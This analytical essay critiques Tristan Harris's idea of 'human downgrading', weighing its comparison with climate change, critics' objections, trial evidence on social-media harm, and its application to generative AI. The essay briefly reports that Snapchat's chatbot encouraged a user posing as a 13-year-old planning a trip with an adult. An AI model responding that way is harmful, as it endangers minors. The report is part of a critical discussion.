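# Tristan Harris's "human downgrading", its comparison with climate change, and its application to AI

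## What Harris means by human downgrading

"Human downgrading" is American technology critic Tristan Harris's term for a group of harms he attributes to companies competing for people's attention. These include addiction, distraction, isolation, political polarization and false belief. Harris and the Center for Humane Technology, the nonprofit he co-founded, introduced the term in April 2019 and likened the problem to climate change. They claim that the harms have a common cause and that each one makes the others worse. They criticized social media and video platforms, especially Facebook and YouTube. The Center later applied the same reasoning to generative AI.

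Harris performed magic as a child and later studied at the Stanford Persuasive Technology Lab, where, KQED reported, B.J. Fogg taught students the techniques that make apps "sticky". Harris told the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2019 that students there learned about clicker training for dogs, habit formation and social influence. Google bought his company in 2011. At Google he wrote a slide deck, "A Call to Minimize Distraction & Respect Users' Attention", which went viral among the staff in 2013, according to Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning*, or in 2012, according to Harris's own account to Hiltzik (2019) in *Ex-Google manager leads a drive to rein in the pernicious impact*. The deck earned him an informal post as design ethicist, but Google made none of the changes he recommended. He told Hiltzik that greed was not the reason and that "it just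 wasn't a priority."

Harris left Google about 2015 and built up Time Well Spent, a campaign that pressed companies to consider how their products affected people's days. It got some results. Apple and Google added screen-time tools to their phones, and Mark Zuckerberg adopted the phrase as a goal for Facebook. But in August 2019 Harris told Lerman, of the Associated Press, that his work "isn't about addiction, it's not about time". He now saw time on screens as one symptom among many.

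Harris presented the wider idea on April 23, 2019 to about 300 people in a San Francisco jazz hall, many of them academics, nonprofit leaders and longtime critics of the industry, according to Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"*. In the talk, titled *Humane*, he complained that public debate had become "a kind of cacophony of grievances and scandals", with no shared account of what had gone wrong. The Center for Humane Technology's *Technology is Downgrading Humanity*, a handout on the same theme, warns that without a name for the whole problem, reformers will work separately and endlessly chase individual problems as they appear. Harris credits phrases such as "time well spent" with influencing Apple, Google and Facebook without anyone on his side writing code. "Human downgrading" is therefore both a causal claim and a campaign slogan, and it could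 succeed as a slogan even if the causal claim were wrong.

### Strengths and weaknesses

Harris likes to quote the biologist E.O. Wilson, who said that humanity has Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology. He draws on this to argue that technology has already overwhelmed human weaknesses. He says futurists missed that moment while watching for a much later one, when technology surpasses human strengths, takes people's jobs and becomes smarter than they are.

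Harris uses magic to explain why the earlier threshold would be enough to gain control. A magician who says "pick any card" has already influenced the result, but the spectator feels free. A doctorate in astrophysics would make no difference, because the trick depends on a quirk of attention that the magician knows about and the spectator doesn't. This kind of influence requires knowing something the other person doesn't, and a system that is stupid in most respects could have that knowledge.

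The argument is sound as far as it goes, but a card trick is brief, has no stakes, and is performed for a willing audience. For software to control society in the same way, people's weaknesses would have to stay exploitable after they had met the same trick thousands of times. Harris thinks many of them do, since a magician can keep misdirecting people who know about misdirection. His critics dispute that software's tricks last as well, which is an empirical question.

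### The race to the bottom of the brain stem

In Harris's account, competition for attention drives human downgrading. People have only so much attention, advertising revenue grows with the share a company captures, and a company that shows restraint loses attention to competitors that don't. He told Axios that the first company to reform "will just get killed". He calls the result a race to the bottom of the brain stem, a descent in stages in which companies appeal to ever more basic impulses because their rivals do.

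In Harris's account, human downgrading starts with small rewards on an unpredictable schedule. Pulling down a feed to refresh it works like a slot machine. Often there is nothing new, but people keep pulling because sometimes there is. Designers also removed stopping cues, the natural breaks where a person might notice the time and leave. His standard example is infinite scroll, where the page has no end.

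Once rivals have copied these devices, companies need a deeper way to keep users, and Harris says they found it in people's wish for attention from others. Follower counts and likes make users compete for each other's approval. Users come back to check how their posts have done and post more, which gives the company free material to hold other users' attention. He links this stage to teenagers' anxiety and to photo filters that reward people for looking unlike themselves.

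The last stage is prediction. Harris describes YouTube as keeping a "voodoo doll" of each user, and every click, like and view adds a hair or a nail clipping that makes the doll a better likeness. When the user presses play, the system tries out videos on the doll and serves the one that should keep the real person watching longest. The doll stands for a statistical model that uses a person's history, and the histories of similar people, to rank what to show next. Harris compares facing it to playing chess against Garry Kasparov. He adds that if extreme material holds people longer, the ranking will drift towards what he calls "Crazytown" without anyone intending it.

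His main figure for the power of these models comes from YouTube's chief product officer, who credited recommendations with 70% of viewing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it shows how people arrived at the videos they watched, not whether they would have watched less, or anything very different, without the recommender.

### How one harm feeds the next

Harris gave the Senate committee his fullest account of how these harms form one system. In his account, competition splits and shortens people's attention. People with short attention spans can exchange only simple messages, "140 character messages about increasingly complex problems". A simple call to action polarizes people by pleasing perhaps half of those who see it and enraging the rest. Outrage then spreads further than calm, people interpret each other in the least charitable way, those who are misread become defensive,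 and trust falls. Isolated people are also more vulnerable to conspiracy theories. Society eventually becomes less able to agree on what to do about anything, which is why Harris calls the problem existential.

Each link is plausible, but Harris gives a figure for only one. He cites a finding by psychologists at New York University that each word of moral outrage in a tweet raises its retweet rate by 17%. (In the Center's handout, the same result applies to "moral-emotional" words, a broader category than outrage.) The first link looks weakest. Twitter chose its character limit in its early days, before anyone could have blamed social media for shrinking attention spans, and doubled it to 280 in 2017, two years before the hearing. Short messages may well polarize people, but they needn't result from a prior loss of attention. If they don't, this link in Harris's chain is actually two separate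 effects of product design.

### Three causes and their remedies

In the April talk Harris named three things that produce downgrading and paired each with a replacement.

- **Artificial social systems.** These are feeds, follower counts and mass broadcasts, to which people have to bend their social instincts. He wants humane social systems, designed around a detailed model of how people feel, decide and behave in groups. A phone might show a lonely user the friends who have said to call any time. Political discussion might move into groups the size of a dinner table, with good questions and a facilitator.
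- **Overwhelming AI.** He means models that predict users better than users predict themselves. The replacement is AI with a fiduciary duty, the obligation that a lawyer has to act in a client's interest. The Center's handout takes this to mean prohibiting advertising models that exploit such intimate knowledge.
- **Extractive incentives.** Companies profit by taking attention and leave the damage to others. Harris proposes "regenerative" incentives, under which a dating app would compete to find people a relationship instead of keeping them swiping. Subscriptions are one route. Another is for Apple and Google to reshape their app stores so that apps compete for trust.

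He scorned smaller fixes, including grayscale screens, ethics courses for engineers and payments to users for their data. He also considered the problem too urgent to wait for more research. Acting without it is risky, because the remedies depend on the diagnosis being right. KQED's *Former Techies Find New Work as Technology Detox Activists* described him as vague about how he would put his ideas into action, which seems fair of the first and third remedies. A fiduciary duty is more definite, since lawmakers have imposed one on other professions.

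### Downgraded from what?

The term "downgrading" implies a baseline, a higher state from which people have declined. In *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (2020), by Robert Wiblin and Keiran Harris, an interview for the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Wiblin pressed Tristan Harris on this baseline. Wiblin noted that people lived in political bubbles in the 1970s, that tabloids have sold sensational stories for centuries, and that television producers put cliffhangers before the advertisements. He worried that critics were comparing the messy reality of social media with an ideal world in which people formed their views by calm reflection.

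Harris replied that text makes credibility easy to fake. He argued that someone spreading a conspiracy theory over live video, frantic and in pajamas, would convince fewer people than the same person posting a link to a site that looks like a local newspaper. That may be true, but he was comparing Facebook with an imagined version that uses live video, and Wiblin had asked about the past. Harris was more direct about past moral panics. He thinks some were right, and that television did isolate people. He considers the scale new, since a few companies' design choices now affect some 3 billion users. He also said that most technology executives he knows keep their own children off social media, which "really should tell you everything", but this is evidence only of what the executives fear.

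The figures in Harris's April talk don't establish a baseline either. He said that people focus on a computer screen for an average of 40 seconds at a time, and that only half of Americans have meaningful face-to-face interactions every day, but he gave no earlier figure for either. He did give a trend for polarization, but it starts in 1991, more than a decade before Facebook existed. The writer Jenny Odell told KQED that the Center still treats a human life as a product that someone can optimize, a different objection that the language of upgrades and downgrades partly supports.

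Harris offers a better baseline in the Wiblin interview, though he doesn't present it as one. He says that a cancer support group on Facebook could work just as well with every recommendation switched off. This compares people using a service with the same people using it under different incentives, which researchers could test. However, it drops the idea of decline that the word "downgrading" implies.

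### One cause or several

Harris says all the harms have a single cause, but he isn't consistent about what it is. In the talk, he says it is the overpowering of human nature. The Center's handout gives the race for attention as the underlying cause and attributes that race to the advertising model. Before the Senate committee, he said it was a growing asymmetry between technology's power and human limits. These explanations can fit together, with advertising motivating the race and the race widening the asymmetry, but they imply different remedies. For example, a ban on targeted advertising would remove the motive for the race but leave the asymmetry in place.

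Wiblin suggested that the internet itself, rather than platforms like Facebook, could explain the spread of conspiracy theories. Even without Facebook, people who believe the moon is made of peanut butter could find each other on a forum. Harris answered that somebody has to build a forum and attract people to it, whereas Facebook automatically recommends groups and sends out invitations. His answer is good but limited, because it implies that the platforms only accelerate something that would exist anyway.

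The novelist and digital-rights activist Cory Doctorow offers a more thorough alternative in *Let's Get Better at Demanding Better from Tech* (2018), where he argued that market concentration explains more than "attention economics" does, because a few dominant companies can pressure publishers and control who sees what. He expanded the argument in his book *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism*, a reply to Shoshana Zuboff's work on companies that profit from personal data. In a summary for Boing Boing (2020), he wrote that the danger lies in what the companies do with monopoly power, and that people who talk about AI brainwashing miss this. Harris, who takes nearly the opposite view, told Lerman that "it's not just the bigness that is the problem" and that critics have to name the business model.

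Harris thinks the companies compete too hard, whereas Doctorow thinks they barely compete at all. If regulators split Facebook into five companies that all depended on advertising, Harris's argument implies that competition for attention would intensify, while Doctorow would expect users to benefit from having alternatives. The security researcher Bruce Schneier blamed both surveillance and monopoly in *Cory Doctorow on The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2020). Harris lists so many harms that they seem more likely to have multiple causes than just one.

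### Taking the industry at its word

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that relies on its target's inflated claims. In February 2021, Doctorow used the term in his newsletter, Pluralistic, for critics who believe advertising companies' boasts about changing minds and then warn of mind control. He has made a similar criticism of *The Social Dilemma*, the 2020 Netflix documentary that features Harris. In an interview excerpted in Curmudgucation's *Cory Doctorow and Tech Baloney* (2022), he objects that the film supposes "tech did what it claims it did".

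Doctorow gave his evidence in Pluralistic in April 2022. Procter & Gamble cut $100 million a year of online advertising and saw no fall in sales. Facebook tried to raise turnout in an American election with an experiment on 61 million users and gained about 280,000 extra votes, or 0.46% (Doctorow writes 0.39%). Doctorow expects even that effect to fade as people get used to the prompt, much as they learned to ignore banner advertisements after the first one drew clicks from 44% of viewers.

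In *Good Intentions, Bad Inventions*, a 2020 primer from the research institute Data & Society, Lenhart and Owens criticize the Paleolithic half of Harris's account. They call the idea that people can't help becoming addicted to technology a form of biological determinism with no empirical grounding. They also say it shifts blame from the platform to the individual, but this charge doesn't fit Harris, who dismisses appeals to self-control because they excuse the platforms.

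When Wiblin told him that advertisements didn't seem to influence him much, Harris conceded, "I think that advertising is not that persuasive overall." He was criticizing a business model that requires technology to get better every year at influencing behavior. His example was a person who opens Facebook to look up one thing and is still scrolling an hour later. This answers much of Doctorow's evidence, which concerns purchases and votes. Keeping someone on a page is far easier than changing what they buy or believe, so a company could be excellent at it and still be poor at persuasion.

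But Harris goes beyond that narrower claim and makes claims about belief, which the concession undercuts. In the April talk, he said the voodoo dolls could "perfectly predict what will persuade us", and he told the Senate committee that algorithms had "already taken control of two billion people's thoughts". Later in the Wiblin interview, he warned about political advertisers who aim fear at neurotic voters.

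Doctorow's own explanation is that surveillance helps companies find people who are already receptive, but does little to convert the rest. In one of Harris's favorite examples, a new mother joins a Facebook group about homemade baby food, and Facebook suggests a group opposed to vaccines. Harris sees a system tilting her towards a conspiracy theory. On Doctorow's account, the system has found someone who was already inclined to distrust the medical establishment. The suggestion fits both explanations, and only a comparison with similar mothers who never got it would show who is right.

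## The comparison with fossil fuels and climate change

Harris compared attention with fossil fuels two years before he introduced the term "human downgrading". In *A More Ergonomic Relationship with Tech*, a talk at Stanford, Harris (2017) said that coal had made societies rich while polluting the world around them, and that the well-meaning people responsible understood the damage only later. He thought the technology industry had reached the same moment. By capturing attention, companies were polluting an "inner environment", and they now had to invent their own version of solar power. He warned that cleaner businesses would not grow in the same way, because advertising is so profitable.

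In a talk in April 2019, Harris turned the comparison into a slogan, calling human downgrading "the global climate change of culture". He didn't credit the phrase to anyone then, but two months later he told the Senate Commerce Committee that the conservative pollster Frank Luntz called the problem "the climate change of culture".

Luntz is an odd source for it. In 2002 he advised Republicans to keep scientific uncertainty at the center of the debate about warming, according to DeSmog's *Recommended Reading* (2014). In *How Political Language Is Engineered*, an episode of the Center's podcast, Harris and Raskin cite Luntz's promotion of "climate change" over "global warming" as an example of messaging that increased partisanship. By July 2019 Luntz was urging action. In *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019), given a month after Harris had warned senators of "checkmate humanity", Luntz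 told Senate Democrats that frightening people "paralyzes them" and that they should talk about the benefits of acting.

### What corresponds to what

Harris uses the comparison partly to argue that the harms he describes have a single cause. He told Wiblin that 40 or 50 years ago separate groups studied dying coral, melting glaciers and disappearing insects, without a theory that joined them. He thinks research on attention spans, loneliness and polarization is at that stage now. But climate scientists started with a physical mechanism. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how carbon dioxide would warm the planet, decades before biologists documented mass coral bleaching. Harris instead starts with a list of harms and proposes a mechanism to explain them.

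The cause of human downgrading is easier to dispute than the cause of climate change. Wiblin had the impression that his native Australia had not become much angrier over 10 or 15 years, although Australians use the same internet as Americans. Harris replied that platforms amplify whatever division a country starts with, so the United States reached a crisis sooner. He may be right, but on this account a calm country is just at an earlier stage, so it's hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

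The other parts of the comparison come from several of his talks and testimonies:

| Fossil fuels | Harris's counterpart |
|---|---|
| Coal and oil | People's attention |
| Drilling and fracking | Persuasive design, and splitting attention between several tasks |
| Emissions | Harm that reaches people who don't use the platforms |
| Banning plastic straws | Grayscale screens and muted notifications |
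| Solar power | "Regenerative" incentives, such as subscriptions |
| An oil company that also runs the pollution satellite | Platforms that hold the only good data on their own effects |

Attention fits the comparison with fossil fuels least well because, unlike burned coal, it is renewed. Someone who wastes Monday evening on YouTube has a fresh supply on Tuesday. The harm must therefore come from what the person would otherwise have done with that time or from how watching affected them. Harris comes closest to describing depletion when he says that companies "frack" for attention. He told the Senate committee that they split it into three or four simultaneous streams, which might quadruple the market while people's average focus falls.

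One can also object to calling attention a resource. Giving a friend attention is something a person does, and calling it a resource reduces it to a supply that somebody could manage better. Harris could reply that he is describing how the market treats people. He told Wiblin that industry values a dead whale more than a live one and lumber more than a living tree, and that in the attention economy "we're the whale". This is a fair defense of "extractive" as a criticism, but it works less well for his remedies, because better-designed products would still direct people's attention.

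Emissions are a better match. Harris told the Senate committee that people who never open Facebook still live among voters who do, and send their children to school with the children of parents who believe anti-vaccine conspiracy theories. Economists call such harm an externality because it falls on people other than the buyers and sellers, and Harris used the term in Chicago Booth Review's *Capitalisn't* (2018). Harm to users arguably counts too, since they neither buy nor sell the advertising, but unlike the neighbors of a coal plant, they chose to open the app.

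Kate Waldock, an economist who co-hosted that podcast, added that something can be addictive without being harmful. She said she won't get lung cancer if Facebook learns that she likes pink and shows her pink advertisements. Her co-host Luigi Zingales answered that showing alcohol advertisements to an alcoholic is a problem. Both points seem right, and together they weaken the comparison, because the same half hour of scrolling could hurt one person and please another, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

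In his testimony to a House hearing, *Unregulated Tech Mediation → Inevitable Online Deception → Societal Harm*, Harris (2020) said that making individuals answer for a business's pollution was like making a passenger responsible for flying a 737 Max. The Center for Humane Technology still publishes a page of personal tips, and the case for them is stronger than the comparison with pollution suggests. Someone who gives up Instagram gets any personal benefit directly, whereas giving up a car does almost nothing for the climate that person lives in.

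### "About a thousand people"

In the April talk, Harris stressed that, unlike with climate change, "only about a thousand people need to change what they're doing", and said that many of them were in the room or watching. A few companies run the dominant products, and their designers can change what billions of people see without replacing equipment such as cars or boilers.

But few people run the big oil companies either. If companies that show restraint lose out to their rivals, as Harris's "race to the bottom of the brain stem" implies, the thousand insiders are as stuck as oil executives. His own experience supports this. His slide deck spread through Google without changing its products, and he told the Senate committee that only external pressure had changed companies' behavior. When Facebook adopted the phrase "time well spent", he complained on *Capitalisn't* that the company had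 co-opted it to mean making time on Facebook well spent, whereas he had also meant helping people get off the screen.

Another objection is that the people who built the products are poorly placed to repair them. By December 2020 Harris largely agreed, telling Wiblin that human downgrading needs "a whole-of-society response" and that the people who created the problems, including himself, would not supply all the solutions. Instagram employees who aren't mothers, for example, will know less about what mothers face when their daughters have body-image problems. He wanted to crowdsource remedies, much as Paul Hawken's book *Drawdown* ranked 100 ways to reverse global warming. Wiblin replied that he knew roughly which technologies and policies would cut emissions, but didn't have a similar idea of what would fix social media.

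Part of Harris's original remark still holds, because a small number of people could make the changes. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg's special voting shares would let him sacrifice Facebook's revenue for another goal, whatever other shareholders wanted. But Harris no longer expects these people to make the changes unprompted.

### Does the harm accumulate?

Climate change is hard to reverse because much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for a very long time. Harris makes a similar claim about attention. His House testimony warned that, unless the government acted, competition for it would "irreversibly dismantle the information environment". A simple model shows how much depends on this:

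next year's harm = (1 − *d*) × this year's harm + *e*

Here *e* is the new harm added each year, and *d* is the share of existing harm that fades each year. As an invented example, suppose harm starts at zero and *e* is 10 for ten years. If nothing fades (*d* = 0), the total reaches 100. If half fades every year (*d* = 0.5), it levels off at about 20. If the new harm then stops, the first total stays at 100 forever, while the second falls to about 10 after one year, 5 after two and 2.5 after three. A smaller reform that halved *e* would halve the level at which the second total settles, but the first would keep climbing at half the speed.

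The comparison with climate change holds only if *d* is low. If the harms feed each other, as Harris claims, *d* could even be negative, in which case the total would keep growing after the companies had stopped adding to it.

Harris's best evidence that harms fade slowly concerns beliefs. In 1983 a Soviet disinformation campaign spread the story that the United States had created HIV as a weapon, and a 2005 study found that 27% of African Americans still believed the virus came from a government lab. However, a belief can also last because people keep finding new reasons to distrust the government, which in the model is a continuing *e* rather than a low *d*. Other harms on his list, such as distraction, may fade within days, so a single *d* is unlikely to fit them all.

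### What happens when people quit

Researchers can stop the harm of human downgrading for one person by paying that person to leave a platform. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,743 Facebook users before the 2018 midterm elections and asked how much they would have to be paid to leave for four weeks. Among the 61% who named less than $102, they randomly chose some to be paid to quit. Those who quit gained an hour a day and spent part of it with friends and family and part watching television alone. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's scores are spread), or about 25–40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as therapy. An index of political polarization fell by 0.16 standard deviations, although dislike of the other party did not fall significantly. Several weeks after the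 trial, they were still using the Facebook app 22% less than the control group.

A much larger trial found smaller effects. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election, in partnership with Meta. The researchers offered one group $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and a control group $25 to stay off for only the first week. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users, compared with 0.27 for the average psychological intervention. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. People who left Facebook spent most of the time they saved on other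 phone apps, and people who left Instagram spent all of it on them.

These trials give little direct evidence of harm that had already built up. In the model, old harm fades at the same rate in both groups, so the gap between them reflects only the new harm that quitting avoided. But the size of the gap limits how much harm could be accumulating. The 2020 trial compared people who differed by five weeks of Facebook use. If every five weeks did 0.060 standard deviations of damage and none of it faded, users would get worse by about 0.6 standard deviations a year. On a different index, young people's emotional state worsened by only 0.37 between 2008 and 2022. The same calculation for polarization gives a rise of about 2 standard deviations a year, while another index rose by 0.38 between 1996 and 2018. The indexes aren't strictly comparable, but the mismatch is so large that most of these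 effects on the individual user must fade quickly.

Harris could reasonably reply that the trials removed one person from a platform while everyone else stayed. Felton (2026) makes this argument about teenagers' mental health in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. A teenager who quits still lives among classmates who organize their social lives online, and distress can spread from users to non-users. Felton adds that quitting for a few weeks may not undo habits formed over years, such as constant comparison with others. Trials that assign whole groups would be a better test. Felton answers one objection to the idea of large social harms, but does not claim to have shown that they exist.

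There is some evidence about whole groups. Allcott and colleagues cite work by Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, who found that Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 worsened students' mental health. This supports Harris's claim of harm, but the cause he blames, a feed ranked to hold attention, can't explain the result because Facebook had no news feed then.

A trial of AI assistants raises a similar doubt about the cause. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues had 625 ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. About 84% used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person, and some participants asked friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked an AI. Two weeks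 after the trial the difference was 0.16, though the two-week group also reported using AI less by then. If a work tool can make people lonelier by replacing small requests for help, some of the isolation that Harris blames on competition for attention may have a simpler explanation.

### Phase-outs, taxes and lawsuits

The comparison suggests treating the attention economy as a polluting industry. One of the six policy directions in Harris's House testimony was to "decouple profit from attention". He later described to Wiblin a ten-year wind-down of the advertising model, with an intermediate stage comparable to hybrid cars. He said Congress might require platforms above a certain size to charge subscriptions, with a subsidized basic version for people who couldn't pay. It might also protect some attention like a national park, by banning companies from making money from under-18s between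 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. Wiblin asked why that would stop teenagers from scrolling, since they would just see no advertisements. Harris said the aim was to remove the companies' incentive to keep teenagers awake.

Subscriptions are a doubtful counterpart to solar power because a subscription company still has a motive to hold attention. A subscriber who watches every night is less likely to cancel. The motive is probably weaker than that of a company that earns advertising revenue from each extra minute. In the same House testimony, Harris himself accuses Netflix, which had no advertising tier at the time, of keeping children and adults binge-watching and losing sleep.

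A tax would leave the advertising model legal but make it more expensive. In *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, Belgroun, Michel and Gandon propose a Pigouvian tax, which charges a business for the damage it does to others. They treat platforms as sellers of attention and advertisers as buyers. The tax on each unit of attention equals its cost to society minus its cost to the platform, measured at the socially best level of sales. If capturing one more hour at that level cost a platform 2 cents and cost society 5 cents in total, the tax would be 3 cents. The tax would raise the price of attention, so advertisers would buy less of it.

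Nobody knows the real figures, so Belgroun and colleagues discuss substitutes. In one, a platform pays nothing for a user who stays under an agreed time limit, and an increasing amount for each user who goes over it. They suggest a similar charge for excessive notifications. They also note that many countries tax carbon even though its damage is hard to value.

That precedent applies only in part, because attention has no unit like the tonne of carbon dioxide, which a government can count even if it doesn't know how much damage each tonne does. Belgroun and colleagues concede that an hour of a good course on YouTube may be worth more than an hour of short videos, and that an exact tax would also have to count the benefits. A tax on minutes would use the measure Harris rejected when he said his work wasn't about time. It could also push people towards untaxed apps, as the 2020 trial suggests,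 unless it covered nearly everything on the phone.

Lawsuits avoid the problem of units, because a jury has to value only one person's injury. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. In June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the award was $6 million. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). The verdict supports Harris's view that companies should answer for their designs, but it concerns one user and can't show how much harm the average user suffers. This kind of case also wouldn't easily cover harm to non-users,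 where the comparison with emissions is strongest.

### Speech is not smoke

A power company would lose nothing if its emissions vanished, but what people post and read online has value. Wiblin suspected that many listeners resist Harris's account of the problem because they fear the solution will give governments or experts control over ideas. He worried more about platforms trying to please politicians than about platforms trying to make money.

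Harris replied that he wants to change how material spreads, whatever its content. He distinguishes freedom of speech from "freedom of reach", meaning that everyone's right to speak does not entitle them to an audience of millions. He cited WhatsApp, which cut the number of people a user could forward a message to at once, and Twitter, which began prompting users to add a comment before resharing a post. He understood that Twitter's change had reduced resharing by about 25%.

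Rules like these are much less open to political abuse than rules about content, but they also slow true and useful posts. The 2018 trial, in which Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook, gives some idea of the trade-off. Participants' knowledge of the news fell by 0.19 standard deviations, about twice as much as their well-being rose.

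## From social media to generative AI in "The AI Dilemma"

In January 2023, people inside AI companies called Harris and Aza Raskin, the Center's other co-founder and the designer usually credited with infinite scroll. Harris recalled in 2026 on the podcast The Great Simplification that the callers warned of a coming jump in AI's abilities and said competition between the companies was out of control. Harris and Raskin interviewed about a hundred people and based a talk on what they heard, which they gave in New York, Washington and San Francisco. That March, ten days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, they released the talk as a podcast episode, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023).

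Harris and Raskin argue by analogy. Social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, because the software that ranks a feed is a simple AI. They call it curation AI, since it only chooses among things people have made. They blame it for the harms of human downgrading and for the breakdown of democracy, and conclude that "humanity lost". Systems that generate text, images and sound, which they call creation AI, are the second contact. They think that a similar race is driving both, and they state the pattern as three rules of technology:

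1. A new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
3. If nobody coordinates the race, it ends in tragedy.

Harris and Raskin's example of a new responsibility is the right to privacy, which the lawyer Louis Brandeis had to work out after mass-produced cameras appeared. Most of their argument depends on the rule that a race without coordination ends in tragedy, which is too strong as stated. Solar panel makers have raced each other for decades, and the main result has been cheap panels. A race ends badly when the winning move harms somebody, and they would have to show this separately for each technology.

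Harris and Raskin argued that action was urgent because society becomes entangled with a technology. By 2023 a teenager without Instagram or Snapchat risked exclusion, and journalists and political campaigns depended on Twitter, so regulators could no longer restrict the platforms without disrupting much else. They wanted to act on generative AI before it reached that point. But as David Collingridge pointed out in 1980, nobody knows what a technology will do while it is still easy to change.

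Harris and Raskin asked companies to slow public release but not research, to show that products were safe before launch, to check who their customers were, and to accept liability if a model leaked. Harris likened public release to testing nuclear weapons above ground. He argued that a slowdown would not let China win, partly because the Chinese government considered such models too hard to control to release to the public. However, the government let Baidu open its chatbot to everyone that August.

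### Did humanity lose?

The analogy depends on the first contact having gone as badly as Harris and Raskin say. In *Optimizing for Engagement*, Harris (2019) gave senators several examples of YouTube steering viewers towards extremes. One was that it had recommended Alex Jones's Infowars videos 15 billion times, more than the combined traffic of four big news organizations. But this compares thumbnails, which most people may ignore, with actual visits. He also cited a Bellingcat study of 75 fascist activists, more than half of whom credited the internet with their conversion. Because the study included only people who were already fascists, it can't show how many others watched the same videos without being converted. According to the hearing record, U.S. Senate's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), Senator Brian Schatz acknowledged that the evidence at the time consisted of samples, scraped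 data and anecdotes.

Better evidence on YouTube came later. In 2023 Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reported on the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020. Extremist channels drew most of their views from a small group who already scored high on racial and gender resentment, and who often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Non-subscribers rarely saw those channels recommended. In 2024 Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared bots that copied real users' viewing with bots that switched to following only recommendations. On average, the recommendations led to less partisan videos than the users had chosen. In 2025 Naijia Liu and colleagues published four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on an imitation of YouTube. Even heavily slanted recommendations barely changed participants' policy views, at least in the short term.

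We can't tell from these studies what YouTube did before 2019, when it began recommending fewer conspiracy videos. Harris mentioned in his testimony that YouTube had downranked flat-Earth videos. He may have been right about a system that the company had already started to replace, perhaps partly because of critics like him.

His claim that fake news spreads "six times faster" comes from Vosoughi, Roy and Aral's 2018 study of Twitter, which traced about 126,000 stories that some 3 million people shared between 2006 and 2017, according to the Social Science Research Council. The figure refers only to how long a story took to reach 1,500 people, as the Atlantic explained in *The Grim Conclusions of the Largest-Ever Study of Fake News*. A more important limitation is that Twitter showed tweets in chronological order until 2016, so for most of the study period people spread falsehoods without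 the help of a ranking algorithm. Harris could still blame the retweet button, though that feature is not AI.

The outrage figure, 17% more retweets per word, resembles a 2017 finding by William Brady and colleagues. They analyzed about 563,000 tweets on gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and linked each moral-emotional word to 20% more sharing. This correlation appears fragile. When Jason Burton and colleagues retested the model in 2021, it did no better than a deliberately absurd one that counted the letters X, Y and Z. Experiments give firmer support. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers consider the relationship between misinformation outrage and the sharing of content* describes two in which a total of 1,475 Americans rated how likely they were to share 20 headlines. Outrage encouraged the sharing of false headlines at least as strongly as the sharing of true ones.

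The most direct way to test curation AI is to change only the ranking. Andrew Guess and colleagues did this with Meta around the 2020 election, giving chronological feeds for three months to some of the 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users in their study. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Harris's view that ranking is meant to keep people there. But their polarization didn't change significantly, and they saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

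Two later experiments on X found that changes to the feed affected users' political attitudes. In 2025 Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reported using a browser extension to rerank the feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Increasing or reducing the amount of hostile partisan material changed their feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, roughly as much as the country as a whole had shifted in three years. In 2026 Germain Gauthier and colleagues published a seven-week trial with 4,965 users. Those who switched from a chronological to an algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize. Their dislike of the other party didn't change significantly. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because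 people kept following the accounts it had led them to.

That last result is some of the best evidence that a feed can keep influencing people after they stop seeing it. But the claim that "humanity lost" goes well beyond these findings. Ranking holds people's attention and can shift some political attitudes, but researchers haven't shown that it broke democracy. Their trials mostly change one person's feed at a time, so they share the limitation of the trials that paid people to quit.

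### From feeds to chatbots

Harris and Raskin's best evidence for a second race was how quickly AI products were spreading. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Microsoft was adding a chatbot to the Windows taskbar, and Snapchat had just given one to its young users. Raskin tested Snapchat's chatbot by posing as a 13-year-old planning a trip with someone 18 years older, and its replies were encouraging. He found this in a single day, so Snapchat could have found it before launch.

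But racing to release a product is different from competing for attention. A feed selects what its users see, whereas chatbot users generally ask for something, and many of them, or their employers, pay for the answers. Subscriptions weaken the motive to hold attention here too, and the company also has to pay for the computing power each extra question uses.

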